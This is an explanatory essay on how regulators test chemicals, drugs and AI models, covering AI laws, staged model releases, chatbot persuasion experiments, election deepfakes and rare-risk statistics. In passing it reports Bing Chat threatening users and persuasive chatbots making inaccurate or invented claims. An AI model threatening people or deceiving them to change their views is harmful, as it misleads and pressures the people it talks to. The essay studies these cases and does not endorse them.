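Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, the EPA has been able to order tests without a formal rule. EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* explains that the agency no longer has to find signs of danger first if it needs the information to review a new chemical or evaluate the risk of an existing one. The agency must also decide on each new chemical before a company can sell it. EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* names only 15 chemicals since the amendment, and the agency has rescinded two of the orders.

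In July 2024 a federal appeals court also threw out an order requiring seven companies to study whether a solvent, 1,1,2-trichloroethane, harms reproduction in birds. The judges held that the EPA had not provided substantial evidence that the test was necessary, as E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders* reports. Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024) adds that the agency could not justify the order afterwards with information that was not public at the time. The EPA no longer has to prove that a chemical is dangerous before ordering a test, but it still has to show that the test is necessary. That burden is much lighter, but still heavy for an agency with thousands of chemicals to get through.

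### Making the seller prove it

The European Union instead put the burden on companies through REACH, the chemicals law whose costs Gee compared with those of PCBs. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance each year must register it and supply safety data, or it may not sell the substance. The data requirements grow with the tonnage and apply even when nobody suspects harm. By 2018, when the last deadline for existing chemicals passed, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

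REACH doesn't guarantee good evidence. The European Chemicals Agency checks only some of the files in depth, and it has found important safety information missing from many of those. But REACH holds the company responsible for an incomplete file, whereas under the American law of 1976, missing data mostly protected the company.

American drug law had already made a similar switch in 1962. Before then, a company's application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, much as chemical companies could later start production after 90 days. The new law required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, and required companies to prove effectiveness with well-controlled studies. A slow or understaffed FDA now delays a drug instead of letting it through, which is one source of the drug lag.

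A company that has to run trials may still prefer not to publish some of the results. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with what had appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies or researchers had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they published three as negative, published 11 in a way that made the results look positive, and left 22 unpublished. The FDA therefore had fairly complete evidence, but doctors who relied on the journals saw much more favorable results.

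### Why a company might prefer not to know

Under the 1976 Act, a chemical company that found a substantial risk had to tell the EPA immediately, but it had no general duty to look for one. It usually didn't have to submit results showing that a chemical was safe. The reporting rule was sensible by itself, but it made testing look like a way to get into trouble.

A company can have good reason not to test a product even if it has no wish to hurt anyone. Suppose a product will bring in £10 million and has a 20 per cent chance of doing £100 million of damage. A £1 million test would reveal whether it is harmful. If the company sells a harmful product, the victims will have trouble tracing the cause, so it expects to pay only £5 million in compensation. Selling without a test is therefore worth £9 million to the company on average. Testing first is worth £7 million, because one time in five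 the company has to abandon the product. If the product is also worth £10 million to the public, society loses £10 million on average when it is sold untested and gains £7 million when it is tested first.

A company that already has evidence of harm has a stronger reason to hide it. Tobacco is the best-documented case, because lawsuits later made millions of pages of internal papers public. By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, including one in which researchers produced tumours in mice by painting tar on them. That December the heads of the large American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. In January 1954 they placed a statement in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research.

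The tobacco companies did pay for research, and some of it was good science. The research also let them keep calling it an open question whether smoking causes disease, long after most scientists thought the matter was settled. Brown & Williamson stated the strategy in a 1969 memorandum: "Doubt is our product." The next year, R.J. Reynolds closed a laboratory that had been studying the effects of smoke on animals and dismissed its scientists. In 2006, a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

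*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", and points out how closely this resembles some recent arguments against regulating AI. The arguments are similar, but this proves less than the paper suggests, because people with nothing to hide also ask for evidence, and sometimes they are right to, as with saccharin. Tobacco was different because the companies had private evidence that contradicted their public statements, which nobody could have known from the statements alone. A regulator who hears this argument from a company would do better to ask for its own test results than to guess at its motives.

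Casper and colleagues give a more useful example, Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023. The chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. No one was hurt, but other developers might have learned something from a report. Casper and colleagues also worry about financial ties to industry, since most computer science academics in one study had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their funding. Few people with the right skills are therefore entirely independent of the industry, though this doesn't show that their results are wrong. Lead research had a similar problem when Kehoe's laboratory did much of the work.

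### Testing with and without liability

The company in the £10 million example would test voluntarily if it had to pay for all the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues published a model of this idea for AI in 2023. In it, a developer first chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their effects on other people are harder to predict. The developer charges users everything the algorithm is worth to them, but suffers only its own share of any damage.

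The developer will sell the algorithm whenever its value, u, exceeds the damage to each person, h, measured on the same scale. Society gains only if h is below u/(N + 1), where N is the number of households, because every household suffers the damage as well as the developer. With 999 households, the developer would therefore tolerate a thousand times as much damage as it should.

If the regulator requires a small test release, which reveals h exactly, and then blocks any algorithm that would do more harm than good, the worst products stay off the market. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that developers will still make their algorithms too risky. For example, a developer might choose between a cautious design worth 8 that harms nobody and a bolder one worth 10 that does 5 of harm to other people. Both would be allowed. The developer picks the bolder one and earns 10, although society gains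 only 5 from it, compared with 8 from the cautious one.

Making the developer pay for the damage removes this temptation. In the model, a developer with unlimited liability designs, tests and releases exactly as society would want, with no need for a regulator's approval. Real companies can go bankrupt, though, so Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer whose liability is capped at its revenue. Suppose an untested algorithm would earn 10 and has a 5 per cent chance of doing 1,000 of damage. The expected damage is 50, more than the algorithm would earn, so nobody should release it untested. But the developer would pay at most 10, so it expects to pay only 5 per cent of 10, or 0.5, and releases the algorithm.

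A compulsory test solves this problem because the developer learns about the damage before the general release. If the test reveals damage of 1,000, the developer withdraws the algorithm, because if it released the algorithm anyway, it would have to hand over all its revenue and would still suffer its own share of the harm. It also has no reason to choose a design that is likely to fail. The drawback is that some algorithms safe enough to release at once have to wait. The delay matters little if the test is short compared with the product's life, and compulsory testing with limited liability then comes close to the best possible result.

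The conclusion depends heavily on what developers believe. In a May 2026 revision that has not yet been peer reviewed, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the risks and that the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Under these assumptions, liability works badly because a developer who is sure its product is harmless expects to pay nothing. To charge for expected damage in advance, the regulator would need to know each developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce the charge. The revision instead recommends compulsory testing followed by regulatory approval, much like the policy that fell short in 2023.

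The two versions contradict each other less than this suggests. The main model in the 2026 version starts with an existing algorithm, so the developer doesn't choose between a cautious design and a bold one, and the earlier objection to approval cannot arise. If developers are overconfident and also choose what to build, there is a case for using approval and liability together. The 2026 result also assumes that policies are judged by society's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator shares. If the developers were right instead, the same policy would hold back useful products.

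Both versions are optimistic about testing. In the first, a test on a tiny group reveals the damage perfectly. In the second, which is more realistic, the chance of learning something is (m/k)^α, where m is the number of people in the test, k is the number that would make learning certain, and α is below one. If k is 10 per cent of the population and α is 0.5, a test on 2.5 per cent of the population has an even chance of success. In Gans's model, a trial of that size would detect a real harm one time in 40. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on whether the harm appears only with wide use.

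### What AI developers must now report

Until recently, AI developers had no general legal duty to test their models for dangerous abilities, which left them in roughly the same position as chemical companies under the 1976 Act. The EU and several American states have begun to change this.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary of the data they used for training. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

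This threshold works like the tonnage rule in REACH. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, since a smaller model could be more harmful than a larger one. But the AI Office can measure computing power without evidence of harm, so the duty to test can apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

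The American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment that describes any part outsiders played in it. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of these developers' annual revenue.

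| Law | What large developers must do | Who receives the information | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | AI Office | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The public; the state's emergency services office | January 2026 |
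| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The public; a state oversight office | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year | Independent auditors | Audits from 2028 |

*Main duties as they stood in early October 2026.*

None of these laws makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model, so they are much weaker than drug law. California requires companies to describe the tests they chose to run, which helps outsiders notice if a company did very little. But because companies choose the tests, a company can look careful by running thorough tests that it expects to pass. The European law goes further by requiring tests, and the Commission can run its own if it doubts the results.

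Illinois addresses a different weakness, that a safety report may not be true. Its audits could show whether a company did what it said. But an auditor can only check a company against some standard, so a developer with a vague safety framework may pass easily. The value of the audits will also depend on who picks the auditor.

Good experimental evidence on that point comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the system for about half of nearly 500 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.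 Judging whether an AI model is safe is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so an auditor of AI models who wants to please a client can probably do so more easily.

### Access by invitation

Much of the outside testing of AI still depends on the companies' consent. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, and its American counterpart have tested several leading models before release under voluntary agreements. Unlike private evaluators, they don't need the developer's business, and they have access to government experts on weapons and hacking. But neither can compel access to a model or block its release, and a company can end the arrangement.

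Companies sometimes restrict their own products while they test them. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos to a limited group through Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of the kind of test their model predicts. In the model, developers run such tests when they expect a large harm to affect them too, but they test too little when most of the damage would fall on other people.

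In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and see how the company uses it internally, which a tester who arrives shortly before release cannot do. This would be a real improvement if the evaluators can choose their own questions and publish unwelcome answers, but much less of one if the company can pick them, end their contracts or veto their reports. For now these are pledges, which either company could drop if they became inconvenient.

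Testers also need enough time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months in the past. A short test is especially weak evidence that an AI model is safe, because testers often get more out of a model as they find better instructions and connect it to other software. A three-day test can reveal a dangerous ability, but if it doesn't, users with three months may still find one.

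Independent researchers can spend longer testing a model once it is on sale, but they face legal risks. Testing a model's safeguards usually requires trying to get around them, which many companies' terms of service forbid. A researcher who does it anyway may lose access to the model or face a lawsuit. Researchers who study social media have a related problem getting data from the platforms. California's law protects certain employees who report dangers, but not academics who discover them from outside the company.

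In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly. Many software companies already promise this to people who look for security flaws. An AI company could reasonably exclude anyone who publishes working instructions for a weapon, but it would have to define the exceptions narrowly. If the company can decide afterwards which research was in good faith, a cautious university lawyer will probably still advise researchers not to test its models.

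## Can experiments show what AI-made disinformation does?

Even with full access to an AI model, researchers learn mainly what it can produce. To judge the harm from *disinformation* (false content spread to deceive), they also need to know how people respond to it.

AI-made disinformation can change an election only if somebody makes it, it reaches voters and convinces some of them, and those voters then vote differently or stay at home. It may also do harm more slowly, if people who have seen many fakes stop trusting genuine reports.

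Experiments suit some of these steps better than others. Researchers can easily compare what people make with and without AI. They can also test whether content changes beliefs by showing it to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who did not see it. Testing how far content spreads is harder because social media companies control that. Effects on votes are even harder to test, because American records show who voted but not for whom, and a shift too small for most experiments to detect can decide a close election.

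### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so at first it published only a small version. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months while doing research on its own and with outside partners. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the largest about 1.5 billion.

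OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The company's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August 2019, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* warned that misuse of the third version, or a finding by a partner, might still change the plan to release the fourth. Neither changed the plan, and in November the company published the full model, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

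How reassuring this was depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Staged release is a form of learning by doing, so the formula from Gans's model applies. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 20 per cent chance that people were seriously misusing the third version. If it had an 80 per cent chance of noticing such misuse, seeing none should have lowered its estimate to about 5 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing, the estimate should have fallen only to about 18 per cent.

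The lower figure seems closer to the truth. OpenAI could look for people discussing misuse or sharing code for it, but a propagandist could download the model and run it privately. OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. It also thought misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently. If so, propagandists might have ignored the third version because it wrote too badly, and their lack of interest would be weak evidence of what they would do with a better one.

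The company was also losing control of the release timetable. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. In 2022, Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the first stage.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave MIT Technology Review a more modest justification. He said researchers would one day need examples of how to handle risky releases, and OpenAI had to create some because none existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned whether it had deserved so much fanfare. The release was useful practice, but as a test of whether language models cause disinformation, it could have found a harm only if someone had been careless.

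Companies can see more of how people use a model when it runs on the companies' own servers. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had shut out five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using its models. This is better evidence than the absence of reports in 2019, because OpenAI could read the operators' requests, but it doesn't cover operators who use downloaded models.

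### How much a chatbot can persuade

David Rand, a senior author on two large experiments published in December 2025, told Scientific American that the results go against the common belief that changing anyone's mind about politics is extremely difficult.

In the larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

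The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American effect was small. After talking to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris, people became about 2 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her. The effects were larger in Canada, at 5 points for Mark Carney and 7 for Pierre Poilievre. Americans may already have had firm opinions about Harris and Donald Trump, but the study could not establish why the effects differed.

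Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

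| Experiment | Participants | Average shift immediately afterwards | Shift later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 British adults | 9.4 points on political issues | 36 to 42% of the shift remained after a month, for one model |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles | 2 to 3 points on preference between candidates, in the US | About a third remained after a month in the US, with much uncertainty |
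| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 people, in four studies | 12.9 points on political issues | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

*Shifts are on scales from 0 to 100. The last row gives the shift for people who answered the later survey.*

The American figure for persistence is weaker than it looks. Lin and colleagues got it by checking whether the people whose answers had moved most were still the furthest from their original answers a month later. Some of those people may have moved for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups is a cleaner test, and after a month the difference in their preferences between the candidates was about a quarter of its original size, too small to distinguish from chance. The 2026 follow-up did compare random groups, although the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance. Its result, that most but not quite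 all of the effect disappears within months, is probably the best available guide to how long these effects last.

The experiments mainly measured persuasion, which doesn't require falsehoods. The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims and tended to be less accurate. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. When they told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

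More worryingly, accurate and inaccurate claims in the 2026 study were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. So a campaign may lose nothing by telling a chatbot to lie, even if it gains little.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The finding on tailoring agrees fairly well with the British results, but the finding on interaction does not. On interaction, the much larger British study is more convincing, at least for long conversations full of factual claims.

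### From paid participants to an electorate

These experiments show the effects of conversations that researchers arranged and paid for. Most voters have never asked a chatbot to debate tax policy with them, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubted in 2025 that many people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey.

Suppose a conversation with a candidate's chatbot wins over 3 per cent of the people who have it, a third of that effect lasts until election day, and 5 per cent of voters have such a conversation. The candidate would gain 0.05 percentage points, or one vote in 2,000. If half of all voters had the conversation, the gain would be half a point. Either gain would be smaller if the opponent had an equally good chatbot, which most of these experiments did not allow for.

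In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. A single conversation with a chatbot therefore seems to have a larger effect than an advertisement, but an advertisement can reach millions of people who never chose to see it.

The length and speed of the AI's messages also matter. In the 2026 study, AI replied almost instantly with messages of nearly 300 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about the length and speed of human messages, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A campaign that sends voters short text messages might have an effect closer to this smaller one.

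People's expectations may also differ outside a study. In the three-country experiment, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral, as the paper's supplement shows. Voters who know that a chatbot works for a candidate may be more suspicious of it. Nature Asia's press release about the experiment, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), says that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which is incorrect for the Americans.

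Some differences between experiments and everyday use could make the real effect larger. People may talk to the same assistant every day and come to trust it, whereas participants usually had no history with the chatbot. No one yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether each conversation only restores an effect that fades again.

Only one of these experiments measured behaviour. In the last part of the 2026 study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The money was real, but participants could give up at most £1. About four and a half months later, neither group was detectably more generous.

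### What happened in elections

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the *Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal, that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already abundant and cheap, and that most people saw few of them, while a small group of keen partisans read the most. They concluded that making more false stories would change little, because their influence is limited by how many people want them and how many they reach.

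The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of political AI use in the 2024 elections, and published the results in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. A *deepfake* is a realistic image, video or recording made with AI. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases, many of which were ordinary campaign material or satire. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and no estimate was more than a few hundred dollars.

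This is an estimate of *marginal risk*, the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. The best-known case was a phone call in January 2024 that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. An impersonator would have cost more, but the organiser still had to place the calls, and he faced a $6 million fine for them.

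Other evidence from that year is consistent with this. In a count of false claims about the American election, "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or misleading captions, were seven times as common as AI-made ones. AI did not drive the spread of two of the most damaging stories, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied a separate database in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* and also found that only a fraction of political deepfakes were deceptive, even around elections.

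The evidence against a flood of effective deepfakes in 2024 is fairly strong. It is weaker evidence about AI persuasion in general, partly because a database contains only the fakes that somebody noticed. The most successful ones may be missing, just as a careful user of GPT-2 would have been. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the small number of cases could reflect gaps in the data, although a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period had only 133 entries.

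Their cost comparison also concerns single images and clips, and the saving is much greater for conversations. In the 2026 persuasion experiment, the researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. A million such conversations would cost about £23 million, while AI could hold them for a small fraction of that. The marginal risk from this use may be considerable, if the conversations can reach people.

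The third reason concerns who can be persuaded. Kapoor and Narayanan think that misinformation mostly appeals to people who already agree with it, and that outsiders are very hard to convince with or without AI. But in the 2026 study, 48 per cent of the people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. Both could be true if people resist a false story about a politician they like but will listen to arguments about policy, though nobody has tested that explanation properly.

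Recent elections have added examples of online influence campaigns but few measurements of their effects. In Romania, the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate, and the country voted again in May 2025. The campaign's main strength was distribution through thousands of coordinated accounts. No public study has established how many votes it changed.

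In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She still won, with 63 per cent of first-preference votes. Nobody knows how many votes she would have received without the fake, so the result cannot show whether it kept some of her supporters at home.

By 2026, campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI for two-way text conversations with the public, according to reports that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. These campaigns could produce better evidence than any database. American campaigns have lists of registered voters, so they could choose at random which people the chatbot contacts and then check public records to see who voted. That would test the chatbot's effect on turnout in a real election, but not its effect on which candidate people chose. A campaign that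 finds a strong effect would have good reason to keep the result secret.

### Why society-wide effects are hard to test

An ordinary experiment assumes that treating one person does not affect anyone in the control group. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption *interference*. Interference is almost certain in an experiment on disinformation, because people repeat what they hear.

Suppose a fake video about vote counting lowers trust in elections by 4 points among people who see it and by 3 points among friends who only hear about it. An experimenter who compares the two groups will find a difference of only 1 point, although trust has fallen by at least 3 points in both. An experiment can also exaggerate the lasting harm if it measures trust the same afternoon and viewers' friends convince them within a week that the video was fake.

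One remedy is to assign whole towns, rather than individuals, to a treatment, so that most conversations stay within one group. This requires many more people, because people in the same town resemble one another and each additional person adds less information. Towns also share national news, television and social media, so the control group would still not be fully separate.

The number of people is already a problem in the simplest experiment. A change of half a percentage point is worth detecting, since Biden won Wisconsin in 2020 by about 0.6 points, and half a point moving from one candidate to the other changes the margin by a whole point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 50.5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs about

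n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5/0.005² = 157,000 people.

The 7.85 is the same constant the ecologists used for their farm trials. The 0.5 × 0.5 measures how much individual votes vary when the electorate is evenly split, and the 2 is there because both groups are samples. Since the formula divides by the square of the change, an experiment to detect a five-point shift needs only 1,570 people per group.

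Testing a real campaign would take more participants. If only one in ten people in the treated group sees the disinformation, the average effect is a tenth as large and the experiment needs a hundred times as many people, or nearly 16 million per group. Assigning whole towns to groups, rather than individuals, also raises the number. With 1,000 participants per town, and 1 per cent of the variation in votes lying between towns, each group would need about 1.7 million people in about 1,700 towns, even if everyone in the treated group saw the disinformation.

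Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking people about their views beforehand. If the earlier answers explain 80 per cent of the variation in the later ones, 157,000 falls to about 31,000. This is one reason the chatbot experiments could detect fairly small shifts. The method works for survey answers but not for votes, because ballots are secret.

Damage to trust is harder still to study because it may take years to develop. Gallup polls found that 72 per cent of Americans trusted the mass media in 1976, 34 per cent in 2022 and 28 per cent in 2025. Most of the decline came before generative AI was widely used, so nobody can tell from the trend how much AI has contributed. A short experiment can test one part of the process. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno studied whether politicians can escape a scandal by falsely calling a true report misinformation, an advantage known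 as the *liar's dividend*. In surveys of more than 15,000 American adults, the tactic won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched it on video. The researchers did most of this work before convincing AI video was common, so the result for video may no longer hold.

Ethics also limits what researchers can test. No university would let them spread harmful lies to a random half of an electorate, so they usually have to remove content from people's feeds instead and see what improves.

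### Experiments on social media

The largest attempt took place during the 2020 American election, when Meta let outside academics work with its staff to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Over three months, the change affected what people saw and how much time they spent on the platforms, but it did not measurably change their political attitudes. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources and found no measurable effect on polarisation.

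Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero. Those who stayed off Facebook may have become slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but this result did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

These experiments are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few weeks has little effect on that person's politics. They cannot show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. A user whose feed shows the newest posts first still has friends with algorithmic feeds, and still reads posts by people who write what the algorithm promotes.

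In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues found a different problem with the experiment on feeds. Partway through it, after the election, Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's usual algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues calculated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by at least 24 per cent. The control group therefore saw less untrustworthy news than usual, and readers could wrongly conclude that the normal algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a feed without one. British ecologists had a similar problem when they compared GM maize with a way of farming that was about to end. The criticism of the feed experiment mainly concerns what people saw, and does not show that their attitudes would have changed under the normal algorithm.

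Meta did not pay the academics, and they had the final say over their papers. But they depended on Meta for data and for knowledge of its systems. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without needing the company's permission. They wrote a browser extension that rearranges a user's feed after the website has sent it. During the 2024 American campaign, 1,256 volunteers used it for ten days. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and the extension moved them down the feed for some people and up for others. In results published in *Science* in November 2025, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people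 who saw more felt about two points colder.

The results may differ from Meta's because the treatments differed. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts directly, while the 2020 experiments changed the order or source of posts of every kind. The extension worked only in a web browser, not in the phone app that many people use, and ten days is too short to show whether the feelings lasted. The study also covered hostile content rather than false content. But the method would work for AI-made disinformation if a model could recognise it reliably, and a company cannot block the study by refusing to cooperate.

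Researchers still need data from the platforms to find out how far content spreads. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give approved researchers access to internal data for studying "systemic risks", which include harm to elections. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the company can ask for changes if a request would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem. The Act also gives researchers a right to data that is already public on the platforms. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing access to this public data.

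Article 40 is a large improvement on asking for permission, and much stronger than the disclosure laws for AI developers, which let companies choose what to test. It doesn't let researchers decide who sees what, so it cannot replace an experiment. But platforms constantly run their own experiments when they try out new features, and the rules let researchers request the results. If a company has already tested a change on millions of users, researchers may be able to find an effect of half a percentage point without recruiting anyone. They would still be limited to the outcomes the company recorded, which are more likely to be clicks than votes. Article 40 covers conversations with a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine.

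## Can a catastrophe be tested for before it happens?

Experiments on disinformation are difficult because the effect on each person is small. A catastrophe would be obvious, but the kind that officials fear most has usually never happened, so their only evidence is a record of nothing going wrong. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how long the record is.

Suppose a harm has probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still believable after a clean record, statisticians usually ask when such a record would happen only one time in 20:

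(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a harm, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/n (the *rule of three*).

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke up in January 1986. By the rule of three, those flights were compatible with a risk of disaster as high as 1 in 8 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 and its engineers at closer to 1 in 100. There had been too few flights to tell who was right. NASA would have needed 300,000 safe flights to confirm the managers' figure from the flight record alone. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in disaster.

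### Counting miles

Self-driving cars suit this method better, because they travel a long way and people know how often human drivers crash. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

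Even very good cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, and then the distances become much longer.

| What the test has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The cars are no worse than people, if they have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' true rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The cars are better than people, if they are really 20 per cent better | 11 billion | 161 million |

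*Calculated by Kalra and Paddock at 95 per cent confidence. The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.*

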